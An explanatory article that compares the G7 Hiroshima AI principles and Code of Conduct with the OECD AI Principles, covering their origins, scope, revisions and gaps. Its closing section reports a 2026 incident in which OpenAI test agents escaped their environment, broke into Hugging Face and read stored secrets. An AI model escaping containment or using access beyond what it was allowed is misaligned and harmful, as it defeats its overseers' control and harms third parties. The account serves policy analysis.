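# The G7 Hiroshima Guiding Principles and the OECD AI Principles Compared

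## What are the two documents, and how are they related?

The OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima Guiding Principles are two sets of voluntary international standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, adopted its principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima principles on 30 October 2023 for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, and presented them as building on the OECD's work.

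The OECD is a standing organisation with its own secretariat, where governments compare policies and agree on common standards. The G7 is an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its presidency rotates each year. The European Union (EU) also takes part. All seven countries belong to the OECD and signed up to its AI principles four years before writing their own. The EU signed up only in May 2024.

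### The OECD Recommendation of 2019

The OECD started studying AI policy in 2016 and concluded that trust in AI and its adoption required a stable policy environment across countries. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to convene an expert group. The group, more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, civil society and academia, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used the group's work to draft the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019, making it the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

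The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations to governments. The name "OECD AI Principles" covers all ten. Under their current headings they are:

- **1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet.
- **1.2 Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values:** uphold these, and the fairness and privacy that the full heading also names, throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight.
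- **1.3 Transparency and explainability:** let people know when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms the information they need to challenge its output.
- **1.4 Robustness, security and safety:** build systems that work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions.
- **1.5 Accountability:** answer for how a system works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage risk at every stage.
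- **2.1 Investing in AI research and development:** support research, open datasets and open-source tools.
- **2.2 Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem:** widen access to data, computing power and connectivity.
- **2.3 Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI:** adapt regulation, allow testing in controlled settings, and make rules compatible across borders.
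- **2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation:** teach people to use AI and support workers whom it displaces.
- **2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI:** share knowledge and develop common technical standards and indicators.

Several of these address "AI actors", the OECD's term for everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, from planning to retirement. This includes those who only deploy or operate the system, such as a hospital that runs a diagnostic system. "Stakeholders" is a broader term that includes anyone affected by AI, such as the hospital's patients.

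In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, the larger group of major economies, welcomed the G20 AI Principles, whose content comes from the Recommendation. The G20 includes China and Russia, although neither has signed the Recommendation itself.

The OECD calls the signatories "Adherents", and governments outside the organisation may join. The original 42 were 36 OECD members and six others, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). By December 2023 there were 46, the 38 current members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU became the 47th in May 2024. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts it among ten Adherents from outside the OECD. That makes 48, although the OECD's overview page gives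 a total of 47.

### The Hiroshima AI Process of 2023

The OECD wrote its principles before foundation models came into wide use. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. They underlie much of generative AI, which produces new content such as text, images, sound or video. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months it had led heads of government to discuss generative AI.

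The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. In their communiqué, they wrote of a need "to immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI". They told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI Process, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a multi-country initiative that has since joined forces with the OECD. RTÉ reported at the time that possible topics included governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

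The OECD was involved in the G7's Hiroshima process from the beginning. In July and August 2023 its staff compiled a report for the G7 on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which the ministers endorsed in the G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement of 7 September 2023. There they also reaffirmed their commitment to trustworthy AI based on the OECD Recommendation, but they wanted a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems as well. They argued that these systems were improving so fast that such a code was among the most urgent priorities for global society.

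The ministers also published a draft list of ten principles, which the G7 changed in two notable ways over the next eight weeks. It extended the first principle from safety measures before deployment to measures across the whole lifecycle. It also added an eleventh principle on data, privacy and intellectual property, topics the ministers had said in September they were still considering.

The leaders welcomed the finished list on 30 October 2023. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, developers of advanced AI are to:

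1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before and during deployment.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after deployment.
3. Report publicly on systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents across industry, government, civil society and academia.
5. Develop, apply and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
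6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats.
7. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education.
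10. Advance international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

On the same day, the leaders issued a companion document, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It has the same eleven headings, with much more detail under most of them. For instance, Hiroshima principle 1 recommends methods such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) but doesn't list the dangers to test for. The Code lists seven risk areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that make copies of themselves. The Code is also the document that companies sign up to. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers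 to commit to applying the Code but made no such request about the principles.

On 1 December 2023, the ministers endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, a package that combined the OECD's report, the principles, the Code and a set of new joint projects. It also included a second version of the principles, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. This version repeats the eleven headings and applies them to everyone in the AI lifecycle "when and as relevant and appropriate", but acknowledges that only developers can carry out some of them.

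This version also has a twelfth principle, on the trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI. AI actors should improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's digital literacy, training and awareness, including on how advanced AI can worsen risks such as the spread of disinformation. The G7 encourages them to share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities. In their accompanying statement of December 2023, the G7 ministers specified that users of open-source advanced AI are not exempt.

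The December version changed less than its title implies, because the October text already extended the principles to all AI actors where applicable, and Hiroshima principle 9 already included support for digital literacy. The twelfth principle mainly gives businesses and individuals that use advanced AI but do not build it a duty suited to their role.

### The OECD's revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD changed its text twice after the G7 leaders' statement. The first change came nine days later, on 8 November 2023, and revised the definition of an "AI system". The OECD's digital policy committee had already approved the new wording on 16 October, so the change was not a reaction to the leaders' statement. The current definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. These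 outputs may be predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI. The new definition also allows for implicit objectives and for systems that keep adapting after deployment. It soon entered binding law through the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

The OECD made the broader revision on 3 May 2024, based on a five-year review, its 2024 Report to Council. The report concluded that the Recommendation remained "fit for purpose overall". Adherents told the OECD that the principles had helped them shape national policy, but some found such general statements hard to turn into practical measures. Some suggested that the OECD examine how well the principles fit foundation models and the most capable "frontier" models, and many thought that more specific recommendations on generative AI would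 help. However, the survey evidence on generative AI is thin, because 17 respondents answered the question about its main opportunities and only seven answered the question about its main risks.

The OECD's revision added passages on disinformation, misuse, safe shutdown and environmental sustainability, among other subjects, and expanded some headings, such as that of principle 1.2, which used to be "Human-centred values and fairness". The EU joined on the basis of this revised text. Its member states' delegations had no reservations, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

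The G7 built on the 2019 version of the OECD principles and published its own before the OECD revised them in May 2024. Where the Hiroshima principles match a passage that is new in the revision, the G7 text therefore came first. Direct copying is hard to prove, but the two processes shared material. For its five-year review, the OECD reused questions about advanced AI from the questionnaire it had sent to G7 members for the Hiroshima process.

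### Addressees, scope and legal force

Governments that join the OECD Recommendation, called Adherents, commit to promoting and implementing its five principles and to carrying out its five recommendations in national policy. The OECD also calls on all AI actors to apply the principles according to their roles, but a company cannot become an Adherent.

In the Hiroshima principles, the G7 governments mainly call on organisations, including companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups, to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The principles are therefore designed as a stopgap. The governments themselves promised little beyond work on tools to monitor what organisations do. That promise led to the OECD's reporting framework of February 2025.

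The two texts also cover different technology. The Recommendation applies to all AI systems, including simple spam filters. The Hiroshima principles apply to "advanced AI systems", which the G7 describes as "the most advanced AI systems", including the leading foundation models and generative AI. This nearly circular description sets no threshold for computing power or capability, so developers have to judge for themselves whether their products are advanced enough to count.

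Neither text is legally binding. OECD Decisions bind the organisation's members, but the AI Principles are a Recommendation, which carries only a political commitment and an expectation that Adherents will do their best. The G7 describes its Code as "voluntary guidance" and leaves each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way. Companies make no commitment under the OECD Principles, so a company that ignores principle 1.4 breaks no promise. Companies can commit to the Hiroshima Code in their own name, though the G7 attached no penalty for breaking that commitment.

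Governments outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima process through a Friends Group. The group had grown to 66 countries and regions by March 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Its members outnumber the OECD's Adherents, but their tie is looser, since the ministry describes them as supporting "the spirit" of the process.

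The rules for review differ too. The OECD's digital policy committee must report on the Recommendation by May 2029, five years after its revision, and at least every ten years after that. The report need not lead to an amendment. The G7 calls its principles and its Code "living documents" and promised to update them "as necessary", but set no date and made no standing body responsible. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see significant potential in this openness.

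So far the G7 appears to have made no use of it. In March 2024 its ministers only reiterated their commitment to the principles and the Code, in *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a list of the official documents kept by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), shows no amended version of either text up to spring 2026. The OECD did update the reporting questionnaire, launching version 2.0 in May 2026, but OECD (2026) still describes the questionnaire's purpose as helping to monitor how organisations apply the 2023 Code.

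## Which values and requirements do the two texts share?

The two texts share most of their values and many of their requirements. The G7 drew on the OECD's 2019 principles for its general commitments, sometimes word for word, and added practical measures for developers. The OECD's May 2024 revision brought its text closer to the G7's on several points, but evidence that the Hiroshima process caused this is limited.

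### The values clauses

Principle 1.2 of the OECD AI Principles and the introduction to the G7's Hiroshima principles both list the rule of law, human rights, democracy, fairness, diversity and non-discrimination among their values. Both also include the idea that AI should serve people, which the G7 calls "human-centricity" and the OECD calls "human-centred values". In 2019 the OECD used its phrase only in the heading of principle 1.2, and in 2024 it rewrote the heading and moved the phrase into the text below.

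Due process is the only value on the G7's list with no equivalent on the OECD's list. The term usually means fair procedure when an authority makes a decision about someone. The G7 does not define it or explain how developers should respect it. The OECD never uses the term, but principle 1.3 serves a similar purpose by helping people harmed by an AI system challenge its output.

The OECD's list is longer. It includes freedom, dignity, autonomy, equality, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights, none of which the G7 names. It also includes privacy and data protection, which the G7 covers in Hiroshima principles 5 and 11 instead.

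These omissions may matter less than they seem to, because both lists include human rights, which cover much of what is left out. The G7 also refers companies to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and to the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Still, a trade union that objects to an employer's use of AI can cite labour rights directly from OECD principle 1.2, while under the Hiroshima text it would have to argue from human rights in general.

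The clauses also cover slightly different periods. The G7 asks organisations to respect its values in the design, development and deployment of advanced AI systems, while the OECD asks AI actors to respect its values throughout the lifecycle, including operation and retirement.

### Phrases that the G7 took from the 2019 text

The G7 ministers' draft of September 2023 was a list of one-line principles. By 30 October the G7 had added explanations, and several phrases in them closely follow the 2019 Recommendation:

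- **Traceability:** In 2019 the OECD asked AI actors to ensure traceability in relation to "datasets, processes and decisions" during the lifecycle. Hiroshima principle 1 has the same three items in the same order. However, developers need only "seek to enable" traceability, and only for decisions made during development. The purpose differs too. The OECD wanted people to be able to analyse a system's results and answer inquiries about them, while the G7 wanted to support testing.
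- **Unreasonable risks:** Under the 2019 text, systems should be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" so that they do not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Hiroshima principle 1 repeats the words about the lifecycle and asks that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". By leaving out "safety", the G7 widened the range of risks. The OECD widened its own wording in 2024, to "safety and/or security risks". Neither explains what makes a risk unreasonable.
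- **Responsible stewardship:** The OECD's title for its five principles is "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". In Hiroshima principle 9, the G7 asks organisations to give priority to "responsible stewardship of trustworthy and human-centric AI".

The G7 also kept the OECD's idea that people should be told when they are dealing with AI, although the wording is less similar and, as with traceability, the G7 asked for less. Under OECD principle 1.3, AI actors should make people aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work. Under Hiroshima principle 7, the G7 only encourages organisations to use labels or disclaimers for this purpose, "where possible and appropriate".

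### The eleven Hiroshima principles and their OECD counterparts

In the table below, "general only" means that the OECD covers the subject but does not ask for the specific action. "None" means that its principles and recommendations do not cover the subject. Provisions 2.1 to 2.5 apply to governments, not developers.

| Hiroshima principle | Nearest OECD provision, 2019 | Nearest OECD provision, 2024 |
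|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduce risks across the lifecycle | 1.4(a) safety; 1.4(b) traceability; 1.4(c) risk management | 1.4(a) safety and security; 1.5(b) traceability; 1.5(c) risk management |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | General only: 1.4(a) foreseeable misuse; 1.4(c) continuous risk management | 1.2(b) safeguards against misuse; 1.4(b) repair or retirement of harmful systems; general only on incidents |
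| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | General only: 1.3(i) general understanding of AI | 1.3(i) information on capabilities and limitations; general only on public reports |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | General only: 2.5(b) sharing of AI knowledge | General only: 1.5(c) co-operation on risks; 2.5(b) sharing of AI knowledge |
| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk policies | 1.4(c) risk management; 1.5 accountability; general only on disclosure | 1.5(a) accountability; 1.5(c) risk management; general only on disclosure |
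| 6. Invest in security controls | General only: 1.4(a) secure systems; 1.4(c) digital security risks | General only: 1.4(a) secure systems; 1.5(c) security risks |
| 7. Help users recognise AI-generated content | None on content; 1.3(ii) awareness of dealing with AI | General only: 1.4(c) information integrity; 1.3(ii) awareness of dealing with AI |
| 8. Give priority to research on risks | General only: 2.1(a) investment in research | General only: 2.1(a) investment in research and open science |
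| 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | 1.1 benefits for people and the planet; 2.4(a) skills | 1.1 the same, plus environmental sustainability; 2.4(a) skills |
| 10. Advance technical standards | 2.5(c) global technical standards | 2.5(c) unchanged |
| 11. Manage data quality; protect personal data and intellectual property | 1.2(a) data protection; 1.4(c) privacy and bias; none on intellectual property | 1.2(a) data protection; 1.3(iii) sources of data; 1.5(c) harmful bias, privacy and intellectual property |

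The 2019 OECD text already had close counterparts to Hiroshima principles 1, 9 and 10, and to much of principle 5. The 2024 revision added the most overlap with principles 2, 3, 7 and 11. It added little on principles 4, 6 and 8, where the OECD text still has only general wording on incident reporting, security controls and research into risks.

### What the OECD changed in May 2024, and why

In 2019 the OECD asked AI actors, under principle 1.3, to foster "a general understanding of AI systems". The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that this includes the systems' "capabilities and limitations", which developers should also report under Hiroshima principle 3. People affected by a system should now also receive information on the sources of its data, "where feasible and useful". This is close to Hiroshima principle 11, which supports appropriate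 transparency about training datasets. In its 2024 Report to Council, the OECD explained these changes only by saying that principle 1.3 could benefit from clarification.

The same rewrite may have weakened one protection. In 2019 the OECD called for people harmed by an AI decision to receive "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the factors and logic behind it. The OECD now extends such information to everyone affected, but only where feasible and useful. People harmed by AI should still receive information that lets them challenge the output, but the OECD no longer specifies that it must be plain.

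The OECD also strengthened its wording on misuse. Systems already had to work properly under foreseeable misuse in the 2019 version of principle 1.4. Under principle 1.2(b), AI actors should now also have safeguards against intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. The OECD reasoned that people can repurpose adaptable systems in unforeseen ways, that malicious actors can use them for cyber-attacks or disinformation, and that misuse can result from human error. Hiroshima principle 2 also covers misuse, but mainly after deployment.

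Two additions deal with false information. Under principle 1.2(a), AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies. Principle 1.4(c) calls for mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity", which the OECD links to people's ability to find accurate, evidence-based and varied sources. The OECD said it made both additions because AI-generated content was becoming more realistic, which could harm democracy.

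The G7 provision closest to OECD principle 1.4(c) is Hiroshima principle 7, on watermarks and similar techniques. Both apply "where technically feasible", but the OECD does not recommend any particular technique. The OECD's aim is also broader, since a watermark can show that a picture came from an AI system without showing whether it is misleading. The OECD calls for respect for freedom of expression in both of its additions, while the Hiroshima principles do not mention freedom of expression.

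The OECD moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 to principle 1.5. Its work on accountability had shown that they apply to all the principles for AI actors and to every phase of the lifecycle. The OECD also asked AI actors to co-operate on risks, where appropriate, with one another and with suppliers, users and other stakeholders. Its examples include hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions.

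The OECD AI Principles and Hiroshima principle 11 both cover intellectual property and refer to harmful bias. OECD principle 1.5(c) now lists intellectual property and labour rights among the areas at risk. In 2019 intellectual property appeared only in the preamble, as a field whose existing laws were relevant to AI. The OECD added it to the principle because generative AI had sharply increased concern about infringement. The OECD also replaced "bias" with "harmful bias", to focus on bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or reinforces stereotypes.

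Some changes did not bring the texts closer. The new OECD principle 1.4(b), on overriding, repairing or retiring systems that risk causing undue harm, has no direct equivalent in the Hiroshima principles. The texts also moved in opposite directions on the environment. In September 2023, G7 ministers included environmental risks in their draft principle on research (G7, 2023), but the final version refers to security risks instead, although Hiroshima principle 9 still includes the climate crisis. The OECD added environmental sustainability to principle 1.1 because its importance had grown considerably since 2019.

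The OECD's changes to its recommendations for governments mostly concern matters that the Hiroshima principles don't cover. It added open science and open-source tools to recommendation 2.1 because both had been critical to AI's development. It added social protection to recommendation 2.4 as one way to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. It also asked governments, in recommendation 2.3, to work together on compatible rules because the number of AI policies worldwide was growing quickly.

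### Did the Hiroshima process cause these changes?

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications made the most direct official connection in *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), which described the review's discussions on generative AI as "in alignment with the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process". However, Japan had led that process and chaired the OECD meeting that adopted the revision, so it had an interest in emphasising the connection. Alignment also doesn't prove that the OECD changed its text because of the G7's.

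The two processes also shared a chair. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) identifies Iida, a senior official at the Japanese ministry, as chair of both the OECD's digital policy committee and the G7's Hiroshima working group. The committee proposed the revised Recommendation to the OECD Council. Iida reported that many countries at the meeting welcomed "productive synergy" between the Hiroshima process and the OECD principles. The committee therefore very likely knew the Hiroshima text well, but this does not show which passages, if any, it borrowed.

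The 2024 Report to Council is more useful evidence because the OECD gave its reasons there principle by principle. It cited G7 priorities for two of the changes:

- **The privacy heading:** The OECD wanted the heading of principle 1.2 to match the priorities of OECD and G7 members. It also cited the EU's proposed AI Act and guidance such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The text of the principle had included privacy since 2019, so this change mainly made it more prominent.
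- **The disinformation clause:** The OECD described this addition as in line with the priorities of both its Adherents and the G7.

The report cites the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its mid-2023 survey of G7 members, for the G7's priorities on disinformation, rather than the later Hiroshima principles. The governments' concerns could therefore have shaped both texts without the OECD copying from the G7's. The G7 ministers said the survey had identified transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and safety as key concerns, and the OECD strengthened its text on all of these in 2024.

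The OECD gave other reasons for other changes. It linked the clause on overriding or retiring systems to the United Kingdom's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, where the possible loss of human control over AI was a key topic. It linked the wording on responsible business conduct to the work of its expert group on AI risk and accountability. It did not mention the G7 in explaining the additions on capabilities and limitations, misuse and intellectual property. Some of the closest matches in wording therefore have no documented link to the Hiroshima process.

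The OECD's public announcements do not attribute the revision to the Hiroshima process either. In its press release, the OECD (2024) attributed it to recent developments in AI, especially general-purpose and generative AI, and its blog post about the update, *Evolving with innovation*, gives a similar explanation. In the OECD's *2024 Ministerial Council Statement* (2024), ministers did support the Hiroshima process and recognised that its principles and Code "complement the implementation of the Recommendation". That statement concerns using the texts together and does not explain why the OECD revised its own.

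The spread of generative AI could explain much of the similarity, even if neither text borrowed from the other. The OECD was already studying the same problems when G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023. It had published an analysis of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in April.

The record supports a modest G7 influence on the OECD principles. G7 governments' priorities contributed to at least two of the changes, and the two processes shared a chair and survey questions. It is unclear whether the OECD took phrases such as "capabilities and limitations" from the Hiroshima principles. The best evidence on this would be the committee's successive drafts and the delegates' comments on them.

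## What does each text ask that the other does not?

The Hiroshima principles ask developers of the most powerful models for specific technical measures, such as outside testing, that the OECD AI Principles do not mention. The OECD AI Principles include protections for people affected by AI and policy recommendations for governments that the Hiroshima principles leave out. Much of the difference comes from the range of systems each text covers.

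### The missing threshold

The OECD principles apply to every AI system. The G7 principles cover only "the most advanced" systems, but the G7 set no threshold for that term and left developers to judge whether their systems qualify.

The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, from October 2023, addressed developers of "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI", which would have included a small company with a modest image generator. The final Hiroshima principles refer more narrowly to "the most advanced" foundation models and generative AI systems, which probably excludes that company. This wording is also harder to apply, because the leading models change every few months. The G7 does not say whether a developer may stop following the principles once competitors overtake its model.

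Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that the G7 avoided a rigid definition so that the text could adapt to later advances. They still consider the definition unclear, and ask whether it should depend on computation, on the size and quality of the training data, or on the kinds of input and output a model handles. The EU chose computation for its AI Act, which places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that members of the European Parliament said the Code had directly inspired parts of the Act, though the computation threshold can't be one of them because the Code has none.

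### Requirements found only in the Hiroshima principles

Several Hiroshima principles address risks that arise because the developer of a foundation model cannot foresee all its uses, and because other companies build products on the model without knowing much about its training. The maker of a medical scanner, by contrast, knows what the scanner is for and can test it for that purpose.

Under Hiroshima principle 1, developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, using methods such as red-teaming. Outside testers may find dangers that a company has overlooked or would rather play down. The G7's Code of Conduct adds that testing should happen in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before deployment. It lists dangers such as that a model might interfere with critical infrastructure, train other models, or set off a chain reaction that harms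 an entire city. The OECD counts testing as a phase of the AI lifecycle and calls for risk management in every phase, but does not say who should test or how.

Hiroshima principle 3 calls for a transparency report with every significant new release. Under the Code, the report should include safety evaluations, significant limitations, risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and red-teaming results. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model, for example, needs this information to know where the model is likely to fail. The OECD Principles also call for AI actors to explain capabilities and limitations, but not for a report on each release. The G7 does not define a "significant" release, and its principle does not call for a report on a model that a company uses only internally, because that model is not released.

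Hiroshima principle 4 covers what developers should tell one another, governments, civil society and academia. It lists evaluation reports, security and safety risks, attempts to get around safeguards, and dangerous capabilities, whether intended or not. If one company finds that its model can help someone make a weapon, competitors' similar models may be able to do the same, so an early warning is valuable. The OECD asks AI actors to co-operate on risks but does not specify what they should share. However, the G7's request is weaker than its detail implies, because developers need only "work towards" sharing, and only "as appropriate".

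The security measures in Hiroshima principle 6 include protection for model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Employees may be able to copy them as easily as hackers can, so the G7 also asks for safeguards against insider threats. The Code recommends storing weights in a secure environment with limited access and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. The OECD Principles call for AI systems to be secure but mention neither weights nor insiders.

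Hiroshima principle 7 is meant to help people tell AI-generated content from other content. The G7 recommends watermarks and provenance data, a record attached to a picture or text that identifies the service or model that produced it. Developers should also try to provide tools for checking whether content came from their systems. The G7 weakened this principle after the October draft by adding "where technically feasible". To protect privacy, the draft excluded information about the user from provenance data, but under the final version the data merely "need not" include it.

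The introduction to the Hiroshima principles contains the closest thing in either text to a prohibition. The G7 tells organisations not to build or release advanced AI in ways that would damage democracy, seriously harm people or communities, help terrorists or criminals, or create substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The draft ruled out certain systems, including any "that violate human rights", whereas the final version restricts how organisations develop or deploy a system. This is arguably more workable, because almost any general-purpose model could help a criminal in some way, but it gives developers more room to argue that their precautions are sufficient. The G7 does not say who decides when a risk is substantial.

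The OECD AI Principles have no comparable clause. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, recommends that international principles add explicit "no-go" decisions for systems that do not or cannot work as intended. The Hiroshima clause would not fully meet that recommendation, because it depends on harm, and a useless product may not be harmful enough.

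The draft of Hiroshima principle 11 called for "data input controls and audits", including safeguards on training data that could give a model harmful capabilities. The final principle mentions neither audits nor such data. It encourages developers to manage data quality to reduce harmful bias.

### Research and standards as tasks for developers

Both texts cover safety research and technical standards, but the OECD assigns them to governments and the G7 to developers. Under OECD recommendation 2.1, governments should consider long-term public investment in research on trustworthy AI and encourage private investment. Under Hiroshima principle 8, developers should prioritize research that reduces societal, safety and security risks. The Code suggests topics such as protecting children and vulnerable groups, and encourages developers to share their results.

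This division makes some sense, because only the developers have full access to their most advanced models. But it also lets each company choose which of its own products' risks to study. Public research under the OECD recommendation could check those choices, so the two provisions work better together.

The OECD asks governments in recommendation 2.5 to promote global technical standards that many stakeholders develop by consensus. The G7 asks developers in Hiroshima principle 10 to contribute to international standards and, where appropriate, to use them. The Code extends this to standards for testing, cybersecurity and public reporting. Developers know the technology best, but they would be helping to write the rules for judging their own work. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells warned in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that this further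 entrenches industry-led standards as a foundation of AI regulation.

### Requirements found only in the OECD AI Principles

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on an AI system's output. Under OECD principle 1.3, the applicant should receive information that lets them challenge the output and, where feasible and useful, a plain account of the data and reasoning behind it. Hiroshima principle 3 covers information for deployers and users, which here means the bank. Sanchez-Graells considers explainability only implicit in that principle, and the Code mentions explainability only as a subject for research.

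The OECD's protection has limits too. It calls for information but not for an appeal, a correction or compensation, and it names no body to hear the applicant's challenge. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* cites CAIDP for the criticism that the 2024 revision weakened the language on contesting adverse decisions and on algorithmic bias.

Human oversight is another requirement that only the OECD includes. Under principle 1.2(b), AI actors should have safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The G7 refers to "human-centricity" but does not ask that a person supervise a system or be able to intervene. According to CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, the EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI, while Japan sets no such special obligation. This difference might have made it harder for G7 members to agree on a common requirement, but the EU and Japan both accept the OECD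 wording, which lets the safeguards depend on context.

OECD principle 1.4(b) says that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system, as needed, if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. Hiroshima principle 2 asks organisations to take "appropriate action" on problems they find after deployment. That could include a shutdown, but the G7 does not ask developers to make sure in advance that a shutdown is possible.

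The OECD AI Principles also cover workers in far more detail. They name labour rights, and under recommendation 2.4 governments should use social dialogue, usually talks with employers and unions, to make the transition to AI fair for workers. Governments should also promote AI that improves safety and job quality. The Hiroshima principles do not mention workers, and the Code mentions them only in relation to training and digital literacy.

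The G7 principles call on developers to use AI against the climate crisis, while the OECD's principle 1.1 also covers environmental harm that AI itself may do. It includes "protecting natural environments" and environmental sustainability among the aims of responsible AI, which would extend to the electricity and water that data centres use, although the OECD names neither. The Hiroshima principles leave out this harm, but the Code, which is part of the same G7 process, asks developers to manage the risks of advanced AI "including environmental and climate impacts".

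The same OECD principle lists reducing gender inequalities as an aim. *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that neither the Hiroshima principles nor the Code mentions gender, and that the Code does not explicitly call for diverse development teams. It adds that companies could still apply the general risk provisions to gender-related harm. Non-discrimination is also among the G7's values, so the G7 texts do not exclude gender, but nothing in them prompts a developer to consider it.

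Finally, half of the OECD's ten provisions are recommendations to governments, which have no counterpart in the Hiroshima principles. Governments should, for example, consider data trusts (arrangements for sharing data safely and fairly), give special attention to small and medium-sized businesses, and develop indicators that allow comparisons between countries. The G7 does tell states to respect their obligations under human rights law, but these already bind them, and it softened the draft by changing "ensure" respect for human rights to "promote" it.

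### A test case: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Two models were involved, and the main one was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release.

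The OECD (2025) lists OpenAI among the companies that have reported on their practices under the Hiroshima process, so it already knew of the Code. The G7 also recommends this kind of test, because the Code advises developers to examine offensive cyber capabilities. The failure was in containing the agents. Hiroshima principle 1 applies, since it covers risks throughout development, but only the Code specifically advises testing in "secure environments".

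Other Hiroshima principles fit the case less well. Principle 2, on incidents and vulnerabilities, applies from deployment, and OpenAI had not deployed the prototype. Principle 3 requires a report only for a release. Principle 6 covers cybersecurity and insider threats, but the G7 seems to have had human intruders and employees in mind, and it is unclear whether an AI agent inside a company's own network counts as an insider. This matters in practice because agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

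The OECD AI Principles fit the case better in some respects, though the OECD did not write them for advanced models. Principle 1.4 applies throughout the lifecycle, expressly including testing, and its clause on overriding systems that show "undesired behaviour" closely matches the situation. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI deactivated the prototype only after the break-in. The problem was therefore mainly the delay in stopping the agents, rather than a lack of means to do so, and the OECD does not say when an organisation should step in. Principle 1.5(c), which calls for continuous risk management, offers a firmer basis for criticising the June decision.

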